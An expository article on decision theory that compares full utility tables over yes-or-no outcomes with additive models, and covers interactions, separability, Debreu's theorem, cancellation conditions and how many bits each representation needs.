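# How many numbers does it take to represent preferences over many yes-or-no outcomes? Additive models and full tables

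## What are the additive model and the full table, and how many numbers does each need?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each way things might turn out, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. If the agent cares about very few things, these numbers are easy to list. The list grows very fast as the agent cares about more things, which raises the question of when something shorter can represent the same preferences.

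In the simplest version of the problem, an agent cares only about binary outcomes, each of which either holds (written 1) or does not (written 0). A combination assigns 1 or 0 to every outcome. For example, someone who cares only about being rich and being famous faces four combinations: both, rich only, famous only, and neither. With n outcomes there are 2^n combinations, because each new outcome doubles the number of combinations.

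A full table stores a separate value for every combination of outcomes. An additive model stores a baseline, the value when no outcome holds, and one weight per outcome, the fixed amount that outcome adds when it holds. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses the example of being rich and famous in *Separability*, an earlier version of a chapter in his textbook on rational choice. Wealth contributes 2 and fame contributes 1, so the four combinations have values 3, 2, 1 and 0. A baseline of 0 and the two weights reproduce the table exactly. The additive model therefore needs three numbers where the table needs four, and the difference increases quickly as the number of outcomes grows.

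### What the numbers measure

Some of the numbers in a utility function are set by convention, and a count of the numbers needed has to allow for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The ranking alone permits any three utilities in that order. We can find out how far apart the utilities are by offering the traveller a lottery, which is any gamble with known probabilities. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, provided the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility (the utility of each prize times its probability, summed over the prizes).

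If we assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75. If we assign them 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok has 4, and the numbers describe the same preferences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz's textbook, compares this with temperature. 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it means nothing to call the second temperature "twice" the first. We can choose the zero and the unit freely. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet a handful of conditions, any two utility functions for those preferences differ at most in zero and unit. Two of the numbers in a full table therefore only set the scale and tell us nothing about the agent.

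### Counting for ten outcomes

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes this counting problem as an exercise. An agent has basic desires about ten logically independent propositions. Choosing each proposition or its negation gives 2^10 = 1,024 possible conjunctions, so a database of the agent's values may need up to 1,024 numbers. The exercise is to work out how many it needs if the values are additive.

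The exercise specifies "logically independent" propositions because, if one entailed another, some conjunctions would be contradictory and the table would be shorter. It includes "up to" because several combinations may share a value. For example, an agent who cared about only three of the ten propositions would have at most eight distinct values to store. Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, treat this as luck that can't be relied on in general. They also note that a utility function over N states has N − 2 independent parameters, because its scale can be chosen freely. Ten yes-or-no outcomes give 1,024 states, so once the worst combination is set to 0 and the best to 1, 1,022 entries remain to be found.

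The number of values an additive model needs depends on what one counts. In the definition in Schwarz's chapter, each attribute has a "subvalue" for every form it can take, and the value of a combination is the sum of the subvalues of its parts. A yes-or-no outcome has two forms, true and false, so ten outcomes need 20 subvalues. To calculate the value of a combination, a program only has to look up the ten relevant subvalues and add them.

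But twenty is more than necessary. Adding 5 to both subvalues of the first proposition and subtracting 5 from both subvalues of the second leaves the value of every combination unchanged. David Poole and Alan Mackworth point out this redundancy in *Factored Utility*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence. Constants can move among the ten terms in nine independent ways, so nine of the twenty numbers are redundant. The model needs only eleven, a baseline and ten weights. Each weight is a proposition's subvalue for "holds" minus its subvalue for "does not hold", and the baseline is the sum of the ten subvalues for "does not hold".

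Eleven numbers give back all 1,024 entries on a scale that someone has already chosen. Anyone still free to choose the scale can do with nine. In the canonical form that Poole and Mackworth recommend, each outcome scores 1 when it stands as the agent would like and 0 when it does not, and the outcomes have non-negative weights that sum to 1. The worst combination then has value 0 and the best has value 1, and any nine of the weights determine the tenth. (One must also record, for each outcome, whether the agent wants it to hold or not to hold. That is a yes-or-no fact and not a further magnitude.)

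So 20, 11 and 9 are all correct. A database that follows the definition literally stores 20 numbers, rebuilding the table takes at least 11, and the agent's preferences determine 9 magnitudes. Comparisons between the additive model and the full table should use the same kind of count for both, so the 1,024 entries should be compared with the 11 numbers, and the 1,022 with the 9.

| Outcomes (n) | Full table: entries (2^n) | Full table: zero and unit chosen (2^n − 2) | Additive: subvalues (2n) | Additive: baseline and weights (n + 1) | Additive: zero and unit chosen (n − 1) |
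|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,022 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,574 | 40 | 21 | 19 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,073,741,822 | 60 | 31 | 29 |

Each further outcome doubles the full table and adds a single weight to the additive model. At thirty outcomes the choice of counting rule hardly matters, since the contrast is between a billion numbers and a few dozen. (How many bits those numbers take up, and how many questions an agent must answer to supply them, are separate matters.)

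### A flat with three attributes

Schwarz illustrates additivity with someone looking for a flat who cares about size, location and cost. We can treat each as a yes-or-no outcome, so that a flat is central or not, large or not, and cheap or not. Let the baseline be 1 and the weights 4 for central, 2 for large and 3 for cheap.

| Central | Large | Cheap | Sum | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
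| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 4 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 4 + 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 4 + 3 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 4 + 2 + 3 | 10 |

These four numbers generate all eight values in the table, and you can also recover them from those values. The baseline is the value in the top row, and each weight is the value in one of the next three rows minus the baseline. If the table is additive, the last four values must then be 7, 8, 6 and 10.

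The weight of 2 for size is its intrinsic value, the amount that size adds to a flat's value while location and cost stay the same. It doesn't measure how glad the flat-hunter would be to learn that her next flat will be large, which is often called news value. In Schwarz's example, she may value 200 square metres of space highly, but learning that she will rent a flat that size could be unwelcome because it suggests a high rent and a bad location. *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory* traces the advice to choose the action with the most news value to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

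As Schwarz presents it, Jeffrey's rule computes the value of a piece of news by averaging the values of all the combinations in which the news is true, weighting each by its probability given that the news is true. Suppose the flat-hunter thinks that a large flat has an 80 per cent chance of being neither central nor cheap, a 10 per cent chance of being central but expensive, and a 10 per cent chance of being cheap but not central. The news value of "large" is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.7. If she thinks that a flat which is not large has a 50 per cent chance of being central only, a 30 per cent chance of being cheap only and a 20 per cent chance of being both, the news value of "not large" is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.3. Learning that the flat is large is therefore bad news for her, even though size adds 2 to every combination in the table. If she came to believe that size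 indicates nothing about location or cost, "large" would become the better news by exactly 2, with no change to the values in the table.

Adding news values does not give the value of a combination, even for an agent whose intrinsic values are additive. The figure of 3.7 already includes what she expects about location and cost, so adding the news values of "central" and "cheap" to it would count location and cost twice. The total would also change with her beliefs, while the value of a large, central, cheap flat is 10 whatever she believes.

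A list of pros and cons can go wrong through similar double counting. In one of Schwarz's examples, a small central flat scores −2 and a larger suburban one scores 0, based on location, size and cost. Someone then adds "short commute" and "can get up later" as advantages of the central flat, with matching disadvantages for the suburban one. The scores become 0 and −2, so the central flat now scores higher, even though "good location" already covered the commute. Weights have to attach to things the agent cares about for their own sake, and all the counts given above are counts of these intrinsic values.

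### When one entry changes

Suppose the last entry of the flat table is 13 instead of 10 and the other seven stay the same. The flat-hunter might value a flat with nothing wrong with it at more than the sum of what its merits are worth separately. No baseline and weights fit this table, because the first four rows still force them to be 1, 4, 2 and 3, which sum to 10, not 13.

The ranking of the eight flats has not changed, so the old weights pick the right flat when she knows which flat each choice will give her. They can fail when she chooses between lotteries. Suppose one coin toss gives her either the flat with all three merits or the flat that is only cheap, and another gives her either the cheap central flat or the cheap large one. Under the original table, both have an expected utility of 7. After the change, the first has an expected utility of (13 + 4)/2 = 8.5 and the second still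 has 7, so she prefers the first, but the old weights rate the two equally.

What the sum misses is an interaction, the part of the value of several outcomes together that their separate contributions do not account for. For two outcomes, with everything else the same throughout, it is

u(1,1) − u(1,0) − u(0,1) + u(0,0).

The interaction is the gain from the second outcome when the first holds, u(1,1) − u(1,0), minus the gain when the first does not hold, u(0,1) − u(0,0). If the two gains are equal, the interaction is zero and a single weight can represent both. For the rich-and-famous agent, the interaction is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0.

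Poole and Mackworth call two outcomes complements when their interaction is positive. Their example is a plane booking and a hotel booking for the same day, where one is of little use without the other. A negative interaction makes the outcomes substitutes, like two outings on one day for a tourist who would enjoy either but not both. The two outings may be complements instead if they are close together at the end of a long journey, since the journey may be worth making only for both.

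Interactions can also be small. In another of Schwarz's examples, an agent cares about being free from pain and being admired. Both together have value 5, freedom from pain alone 0, admiration alone 1, and neither −5. Admiration adds 6 when the agent is in pain and 5 when the agent is not, so the interaction is 5 − 0 − 1 − 5 = −1. An additive model could approximate these values closely but not match them exactly.

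The choice of scale does not affect whether an interaction is zero, because a constant added to all four entries cancels out and a change of unit multiplies the result by a positive number. An interaction of −1 is therefore small or large only compared with other differences on the same scale, such as the 5 and the 6 here. Its sign depends on how the outcomes are described. If the first outcome is described as "in pain" instead of "free from pain", the same four values give +1.

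In the altered flat table, the interaction between "central" and "large" is 7 − 5 − 3 + 1 = 0 among expensive flats and 13 − 8 − 6 + 4 = 3 among cheap ones. The extra 3 appears only when a flat has all three merits, so this is an interaction of order three, where the order is the number of outcomes involved. Adding a fifth number to the additive model, a bonus of 3 for flats that are central, large and cheap, makes it match the table. An arbitrary table of three outcomes may also need a term for each pair. The baseline, three weights, three pair terms and one triple term then make eight numbers, as many as the full table has entries.

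## When can a sum of weights replace the full table?

An additive model can reproduce a full table of utilities if and only if every interaction is zero. Checking this entry by entry requires the whole table, which the additive model is meant to make unnecessary. Decision theorists have therefore looked for conditions on an agent's preferences that guarantee a sum of weights is enough. Which condition applies depends on whether the agent compares lotteries or only combinations that are certain to occur.

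### Preferences over lotteries

For lotteries, the condition is additive independence. Bacchus and Grove define it as indifference between any two lotteries that agree on the probability of each individual outcome. An agent with such preferences cares how likely each outcome is, but not whether outcomes tend to occur together or separately.

Outcomes are additively independent if and only if the agent's utility function is additive. To prove this for two outcomes, suppose first that the utility function is additive, with baseline b and weights w1 and w2. Utility includes w1 exactly when the first outcome holds and w2 exactly when the second does, so a lottery in which they hold with probabilities p1 and p2 has expected utility b + w1·p1 + w2·p2. Two lotteries with the same p1 and p2 therefore have the same expected utility, and the agent is indifferent between them.

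Now suppose that the outcomes are additively independent. Consider a coin toss between having both outcomes and having neither, and another coin toss between having only the first and having only the second. Both tosses give each outcome a probability of 1/2, so the agent must be indifferent between them:

½u(1,1) + ½u(0,0) = ½u(1,0) + ½u(0,1).

Doubling this and moving everything to one side gives u(1,1) − u(1,0) − u(0,1) + u(0,0) = 0. The interaction is therefore zero, so a baseline and two weights fit all four values.

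The argument extends to any number of outcomes. Indifference between the same pair of coin tosses, with all other outcomes held fixed, shows that no two outcomes interact, whatever values the others have. The gain from an outcome therefore doesn't change when any other outcome switches from 0 to 1. Switching the others one at a time shows that the gain is the same for every combination of them, so one weight per outcome is enough. The coin tosses between flats in the altered flat table tested this with "cheap" held fixed, and the flat-hunter was not indifferent.

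Bacchus and Grove use the example of an agent who cares about health and wealth. In the table, I call the two lotteries "even" and "all-or-nothing".

| Combination | Value | Even lottery | All-or-nothing lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy and wealthy | 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Healthy only | 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Wealthy only | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Expected utility | | 2 | 2.5 |

Both lotteries give a 1/2 chance of health and a 1/2 chance of wealth, but the agent prefers the all-or-nothing lottery. Health and wealth are therefore not additively independent for this agent. The interaction is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2, so the expected utility of any lottery is 2 times the probability of health, plus 1 times the probability of wealth, plus 2 times the probability of having both. Moving from the even lottery to the all-or-nothing one raises the probability of having both from 1/4 to 1/2,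 which adds 0.5, the whole difference in expected utility. If the interaction were negative, the agent would prefer lotteries that make having both less likely, given the same chance of each.

The same agent satisfies a weaker condition, utility independence, under which preferences between lotteries over one outcome do not depend on how the other is fixed. Whether wealthy or not, the agent prefers a higher chance of health. But health adds 4 to the value when the agent is wealthy and only 2 when the agent is not, so utility independence settles the direction of the gain and leaves its size open. A single weight needs the size to be constant too. (Additive independence can also hold between some outcomes only once others are fixed, which permits a sum of small tables instead of a sum of weights.)

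### Rankings without lotteries

When no lotteries are involved, a sum of weights only has to put the combinations in the agent's order, as the old weights still did for the altered flat table. The health-and-wealth agent ranks having both first, then health only, then wealth only, then neither. Weights of 2 for health and 1 for wealth preserve this order, with sums of 3, 2, 1 and 0. So the additive model can represent this agent's ranking, even though it can't represent the agent's preferences over lotteries. Other weights, such as 10 and 1, give the same ranking.

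*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes weak and strong forms of the relevant condition on rankings, called separability. Preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of two combinations that differ in only one position never depends on the other positions. With yes-or-no outcomes, this means that for each outcome, the agent always wants it to hold, always wants it not to hold, or never minds. Preferences are strongly separable if the ranking of two combinations that differ in any number of positions never depends on the positions they share.

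A small change to the flat-hunter's original table gives preferences that are weakly but not strongly separable. Recall that the baseline was 1 and that "central", "large" and "cheap" had weights of 4, 2 and 3. Raise the value of a flat that is large and cheap but not central from 6 to 9. (Perhaps a low rent leaves her money for taxis, so that she can put up with the suburbs.)

| | Central but not large | Large but not central |
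|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 5 | 3 |
| Cheap | 8 | 9 |

The other four flats keep their values. Adding a merit to any flat still improves it, so her preferences are weakly separable. Strong separability fails because she prefers central to large among expensive flats and large to central among cheap ones. No weights could produce this ranking, because "central" would need a greater weight than "large" for expensive flats and a smaller one for cheap flats.

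Any ranking that comes from weights is strongly separable, because the outcomes that two combinations share add the same amount to both sums and so cannot affect which sum is larger. The harder question is whether every strongly separable ranking comes from weights.

### Debreu's theorem

The economist Gérard Debreu gave a positive answer in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, for attributes that vary continuously. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, sets out what the theorem assumes. Each attribute takes its values in a connected space, which for present purposes means a range without gaps, such as rents or floor areas. At least three attributes matter to the agent. The agent can compare any two combinations, and the comparisons are transitive. They are also continuous, so that if one flat is better than another,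 flats similar enough to the better one are better too. Under these assumptions, the ranking comes from a sum of continuous subvalues if and only if it is strongly separable. (Debreu's original version has one more topological assumption, also called "separability" but unrelated to the kind discussed here. Later work showed that the theorem doesn't need it.)

If only two attributes matter, the theorem needs a further condition. One version, the Thomsen condition, concerns indifference. Suppose a flat of size a at rent t is exactly as good as one of size b at rent s, and size b at rent u is as good as size c at rent t. Then size a at rent u must be as good as size c at rent s. This holds in an additive model because each indifference equates two sums of subvalues, and when we add the two equations, the subvalues of b and t appear once on each side and cancel.

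Continuity matters because it lets the agent use one attribute to measure another. Suppose a tenant would pay exactly £80 a month more for 50 square metres than for 40. Starting from the same rent, we can then look for the size for which the tenant would pay exactly £80 more than for 50 square metres. This gives us two steps in size that are equal in value, and we can repeat the process to get more. Strong separability ensures that these steps remain equal in every location. The method relies on what Wakker calls restricted solvability: if a flat is better than some rival at a low rent and worse at a high rent, there is a rent in between at which the two are equally good.

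Yes-or-no outcomes have no such in-between values. In the original flat table, a central, large, expensive flat has value 7. A central flat that isn't large has value 5 if it is expensive and 8 if it is cheap, and there is no setting between cheap and expensive that would give it value 7. In topological terms, the set containing just 0 and 1 is not connected, because it splits into two separate pieces, so Debreu's theorem does not apply to agents who care only about binary outcomes.

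Adding one or two continuous attributes to a list of binary ones is not enough for strong separability alone to guarantee an additive utility. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that at least three attributes must be solvable for that guarantee, or at least two if the Thomsen condition also holds. With fewer, there are examples that have no additive utility.

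Schwarz's textbook states the theorem more broadly, mentioning a further technical condition only for uncountably many combinations and setting it aside. A list of binary outcomes has only finitely many combinations, so this version implies that a sum can represent any complete, transitive and strongly separable ranking of them, which is already false for five outcomes. (The textbook's exercise about storing an agent's values for ten propositions is unaffected, because it assumes additivity outright.) With binary outcomes, the theorem's conclusion fails without continuity. Wakker grants that continuity has no testable content by itself, but warns that it may acquire such content in combination with the other conditions.

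### Where strong separability runs out

The counterexample comes from the study of probability. A combination of binary outcomes can be written as the set of outcomes that hold. If the outcomes are numbered from 1 to 5, the set {1,3} means that outcomes 1 and 3 hold and the others do not. Assume that the agent wants every outcome to hold and is never indifferent between two different sets. (An outcome the agent wants to avoid can be replaced by its negation.) Strong separability then means that, for any set C that shares no outcomes with A or B, A ranks above B exactly when A together with C ranks above B together with C.

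Bruno de Finetti proposed this as an axiom for judging which of two events is more probable. In that setting, the numbers stand for possible states of the world, and the weights are their probabilities. *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability* (Conder and Slinko, 2004) recounts that de Finetti asked in 1931 whether every ranking that satisfies the axiom comes from some assignment of probabilities. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that it does for up to four states but need not for five. The same holds for preferences over binary outcomes. *Notes on Separability of Preferences* (2023) reports that Bradley, Hodge and Kilgour reached the result for preferences by enumerating all the cases up to four, and suspected that the agreement up to four was a coincidence due to the small number of cases.

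Maclagan, in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, gives a strongly separable ranking of all 32 sets of five outcomes that includes the following comparisons:

- {4} is below {1,2}
- {2,3} is below {1,4}
- {1,5} is below {2,4}
- {1,2,4} is below {3,5}

Suppose that weights w1 to w5 produced this ranking. Then

w4 < w1 + w2
w2 + w3 < w1 + w4
w1 + w5 < w2 + w4
w1 + w2 + w4 < w3 + w5.

The four left-hand sides add up to 2w1 + 2w2 + w3 + 2w4 + w5, and so do the four right-hand sides. If all four inequalities held, the left-hand total would be smaller than the right-hand total, so no weights can satisfy all four.

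Starting from weights that almost work shows how strong separability allows such a ranking. Maclagan notes that weights of 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22 produce a ranking very close to hers. These weights give the following totals.

| Set that should rank lower | Total | Set that should rank higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {4} | 20 | {1,2} | 17 |
| {2,3} | 26 | {1,4} | 27 |
| {1,5} | 29 | {2,4} | 30 |
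| {1,2,4} | 37 | {3,5} | 38 |
| Sum | 112 | Sum | 112 |

Three of the comparisons hold by a margin of 1, and {4} against {1,2} fails by 3. Swapping {4} and {1,2} in the ranking corrects that last comparison. Strong separability then requires the same swap wherever the same other items are added to both sets, so {3,4} must trade places with {1,2,3}, {4,5} with {1,2,5}, and {3,4,5} with {1,2,3,5}. The two sets in each pair are adjacent in the ranking, so the swaps change no other comparison. The new ranking is still strongly separable, and it contains all four comparisons, which no weights can satisfy together.

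Stelzer (1967), in *Some Results Concerning Subjective Probability Structures with Semiorders*, presents the 1959 counterexample by assigning numbers to five items so that three narrow comparisons add up to a fourth, and then reversing the fourth. To confirm that the reversal broke none of de Finetti's axioms, he wrote a Fortran program to check each one.

An additive model can come close to a ranking even when no weights reproduce it exactly. For Maclagan's ranking, weights of 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 never put two sets in the wrong order, but they tie nine pairs of sets where the ranking has a strict preference. All nine ties follow from the four comparisons listed above, so five weights and four yes-or-no facts about how to break those ties recover the entire ranking. Conder and Slinko found by computer that every strongly separable ranking of five outcomes that lacks exact weights (30 of 546,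 if the order of the single outcomes is fixed) has weights that produce ties but no reversals. With six or more outcomes, there are rankings for which every choice of weights reverses at least one comparison.

The limit of four applies only to yes-or-no outcomes. If attributes can take three values, two attributes are enough for a counterexample. *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures* (Slinko, 2007) repeats one from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in which one attribute has the values 1, 2 and 3 and the other a, b and c. The ranking, from worst to best, is 1a, 1b, 2a, 2b, 3a, 1c, 2c, 3b, 3c. With one attribute fixed, a higher number or later letter is always better, so each attribute is separable from the other. But 1b is below 2a, 3a is below 1c, and 2c is below 3b. Each of the six values appears once on the lower side of these comparisons and once on the higher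 side, so both sides would have the same total weight, and no sum of weights can produce this ranking.

### Cancellation conditions

These counterexamples all have the same form. The agent ranks one set above another in each of several comparisons, and each outcome appears as often among the lower-ranked sets as among the higher-ranked ones. The two groups of sets then have the same total weight, whatever the weights are, so no weights can represent the ranking. The m-th cancellation condition, written C_m, is that no m distinct comparisons cancel in this way, even if some are counted more than once. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved in effect that a strongly separable ranking comes from weights if and only if it satisfies C_m for every m.

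The example above shows that the conditions are necessary. To see why they are also sufficient, we can write each comparison as a row of n numbers, with 1 for an outcome that only the higher-ranked set contains, −1 for an outcome that only the lower-ranked set contains, and 0 for any other. Weights agree with the comparison if the numbers in its row, each multiplied by the corresponding weight, have a positive total. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, either some weights make the total positive for every row, or some of the rows, each repeated a suitable number of times, add up to zero in every column. The second possibility would violate a cancellation condition, so the weights must exist if all the conditions hold.

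Dana Scott's 1964 version, which Stelzer states, also covers agents who are indifferent between some sets. Suppose we have a list of pairs of sets (A_i, B_i), and each outcome appears as often among the A's as among the B's. If A_i is at least as good as B_i in every pair but one, then B_i must be at least as good as A_i in the remaining pair. Transitivity is a special case. If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, we can list the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A). Each set appears once on each side, so A must be at least as good as C. Strong separability follows from Scott's condition in a similar way.

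If a ranking of sure combinations violates cancellation, the ranking alone shows that the utilities of an agent who maximizes expected utility contain interactions. Maclagan's four comparisons give an example. Suppose one lottery gives an equal chance of each of the lower-ranked sets {4}, {2,3}, {1,5} and {1,2,4}, and another gives an equal chance of each of the higher-ranked sets {1,2}, {1,4}, {2,4} and {3,5}. In both lotteries, outcomes 1, 2 and 4 each hold with probability 1/2, and outcomes 3 and 5 each hold with probability 1/4, so under additive independence the agent would be indifferent. But each prize in the second lottery ranks above its counterpart in the first, in the order listed, so an agent with this ranking who maximizes expected utility must prefer the second.

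With six outcomes the conflict can be sharper. Slinko describes rankings that permit what he calls a sure loss when the comparisons are treated as bets. In terms of lotteries, the agent wants every outcome, yet prefers one lottery to another that makes each individual outcome more likely. An expected-utility maximizer can consistently have such preferences, because interactions between outcomes may outweigh their individual contributions. No additive model could approximate these preferences, since any positive weights would favour the other lottery.

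To be sure that a ranking comes from weights, one only has to check lists of comparisons up to a certain length. Fishburn showed that lists of two or three can never cancel if the ranking is transitive and strongly separable, so C_4 is the first condition that adds anything. Lists longer than n + 1 need no checking, because each comparison is a row of n numbers, and if a list of such rows cancels, so does some selection of at most n + 1 of them. Fishburn wrote f(n) for the smallest k such that C_4 up to C_k guarantee weights for every strongly separable ranking of n outcomes. The 1959 work implies that f(n) is at most n + 1. Fishburn proved in 1997 that it is at least n − 1 for five or more outcomes. He also showed that f(5) = 4 and conjectured that f(n) is always n − 1.

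Conder and Slinko confirmed the conjecture for six outcomes, where f(6) = 5, and refuted it for seven. Their counterexample starts from weights of 27, 25, 24, 22, 19, 15 and 11, which leave several pairs of sets tied. For example, outcomes 1 and 5 together weigh 46, and so do 3 and 4. All the ties follow from seven basic ones. Conder and Slinko chose the weights so that no six of the seven resulting comparisons cancel by themselves, then broke the ties in directions that make all seven cancel together. No weights produce the resulting ranking, but checking every list of up to six comparisons would reveal nothing wrong with it. So f(7) is at least 7.

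They proposed instead that f(n) = n for seven or more outcomes. Slinko reports that Conder later showed f(n) ≥ n for every n from 7 to 13, and that Marshall did so for many primes above 131. When Slinko revised his survey in 2008, it was still unknown whether f(7) is 7 or 8.

| Outcomes (n) | Longest list of distinct comparisons one may need, f(n) |
|---|---|
| up to 4 | none: strong separability suffices |
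| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 or 8 |
| 8 to 13 | n or n + 1 |

These bounds limit the length of each list, but the number of lists still grows very quickly with n. With the complete ranking, it is easier to search for the weights directly using linear programming, as Conder and Slinko did in their enumerations. The search either finds weights that fit or shows that some list of comparisons cancels. But it requires a ranking of all 2^n combinations, so an agent with thirty yes-or-no outcomes would have to rank about a billion.

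## How much information and how many questions does each model need?

Comparing 11 numbers with 1,024 assumes that every number takes the same space to store. That assumption fails if numbers can have unlimited precision, because one number can then hold a whole table. The eight values in the flat-hunter's original table are 1, 5, 3, 4, 7, 8, 6 and 10. Writing each with two digits and joining them gives 0.0105030407080610, and anyone who knows the rule can read all eight values from it. This saves no space, since all the digits are still there. A fair comparison counts digits, and the usual unit is the bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Since k bits can distinguish 2^k possibilities, picking out one item from a list of N takes log2 N bits, rounded up.

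The number of bits needed to store utilities depends on how coarsely we round them. If the database for ten propositions stores each of its 1,024 values with 8 bits, the full table takes 8,192 bits. The additive model has eleven numbers, and their rounding errors can add up, so each number needs up to 4 extra bits to guarantee the same accuracy. The additive model therefore takes at most 11 × 12 = 132 bits.

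### Counting rankings

Rankings of sure combinations need no rounding, because there are only finitely many of them. With n outcomes, there are (2^n)! rankings without ties. To count those that come from weights, we can first assume that the agent wants every outcome and number the outcomes from lightest to heaviest. With three outcomes, the ranking then depends only on whether the first two together outweigh the third, so two rankings are possible. *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*, an entry in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives 2, 14 and 516 for three, four and five outcomes. Multiplying by n! accounts for every order of weight, and multiplying by 2^n accounts for the agent wanting or not wanting each outcome. For three outcomes, this gives 2 × 6 × 8 = 96 rankings.

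| Outcomes | Additive rankings | All rankings | Bits, additive | Bits, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96 | 8! = 40,320 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 5,376 | 16! ≈ 2.1 × 10^13 | 12 | 44 |
| 5 | 1,981,440 | 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10^35 | 21 | 118 |
| 6 | 5,722,536,960 | 64! ≈ 1.3 × 10^89 | 32 | 296 |
| 7 | ≈ 1.4 × 10^14 | 128! ≈ 3.9 × 10^215 | 47 | 716 |

(The bits are logarithms to the nearest whole number.)

A geometric picture that Maclagan uses shows how the additive column grows. Treat the n weights as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. For any two sets A and B with no outcome in common, a flat surface through the origin separates the points where A outweighs B from those where B outweighs A. Together these surfaces divide the space into regions, one for each additive ranking. Each outcome can belong to A, to B or to neither, and swapping A and B gives the same surface, so there are (3^n −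 1)/2 surfaces. For two or more outcomes, m surfaces through the origin make at most m^n regions. There are therefore fewer than 3^(n²) additive rankings, and about 1.6n² bits are always enough to identify one.

The number of bits must also grow at least about as fast as n². Suppose k outcomes already have weights and the differences between their totals are all distinct. As the next weight increases from zero, it passes (3^k − 1)/2 of these differences, and the ranking changes each time. The next outcome therefore multiplies the number of rankings by at least (3^k + 1)/2. Multiplying these factors gives a lower bound of roughly 0.8n² bits for large n.

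An arbitrary ranking takes log2((2^n)!) bits, or approximately (n − 1.44) × 2^n. For ten outcomes this is 8,769 bits, compared with at most 159 for an additive ranking. For thirty outcomes it is about 31 billion bits, or nearly four gigabytes, while an additive ranking fits in 180 bytes.

Strongly separable rankings that no weights can reproduce are rare with five outcomes but soon become common. By Maclagan's counts, they make up 45,257 of 169,444 strongly separable rankings with six outcomes, or 27 per cent, and 345,462,603 of 560,043,206 with seven, or 62 per cent. She leaves open whether the additive share shrinks to zero as n grows. Even with seven outcomes, identifying a strongly separable ranking takes only about 1.4 bits more than identifying an additive one. At these sizes, strong separability alone gives nearly all of the saving in bits, and the main further benefit of additivity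 is that weights make a ranking easy to compute with.

### How large the weights must be

A position in a list of rankings takes few bits, but it doesn't let anyone calculate which of two combinations is better. Weights do, so the number of bits they take up matters. Suppose the weights are positive whole numbers. A ranking without ties needs 2^n different totals between 0 and n times the largest weight, so the largest weight must be at least (2^n − 1)/n. *A bandwidth refinement of the Erdős distinct subset sums bound* (2026) starts from this count and reviews the attempts to improve on it. In *New approaches to the Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem*, Hasratyan and Ruszinkó (2026) give a new proof of the best known bound, about 0.8 × 2^n/√n for large n. They show that for ten outcomes, some weight must be at least 252.

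With the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination of outcomes has a different total, and the largest weight for ten outcomes is 512. Tom Bohman constructed sets with a somewhat smaller largest weight, below 0.22002 × 2^n for all large n. Paul Erdős asked whether the largest weight must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Hasratyan and Ruszinkó mention a claim that the AI model GPT-6 Astra proved in 2026 that it need not be. Either way, storing the largest weight in any ranking without ties takes close to n bits or more.

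Some additive rankings need much larger weights than this. This follows from results on threshold functions, which output yes or no depending on whether a weighted sum exceeds a cutoff. Every additive ranking contains a threshold function, because it compares each set of outcomes with the set of all the others. The function outputs yes when the outcomes in the set outweigh the rest. Håstad proved in *On the size of weights for threshold gates* that when n is a power of 2, some threshold functions of this kind need whole-number weights of (n log2 n)/2 − n bits, apart from smaller terms. An additive ranking that contains one of these functions needs weights at least as large.

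The size of the weights needed also has an upper limit. For threshold functions, Håstad credits Saburo Muroga with showing that weights of at most 2^(−n) × (n+1)^((n+1)/2) are enough. Similar reasoning works for rankings. Among all the weights that make every comparison hold by a margin of at least 1, we can choose some for which n independent comparisons hold by exactly 1. This gives n equations whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. Solving them gives the weights as fractions with a common denominator. After we multiply by that denominator, no weight exceeds n^(n/2). For ten outcomes the limit is 100,000, or 17 bits per weight.

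In the worst case, n weights take on the order of n² log n bits, a little more than the n² bits needed to identify the ranking. The worst case may be unusual. Håstad notes that for a threshold function with randomly drawn weights, whole numbers with on the order of n bits each will very probably represent the same function. He doubts that this settles how many bits a typical threshold function needs, since there are other ways to choose one at random.

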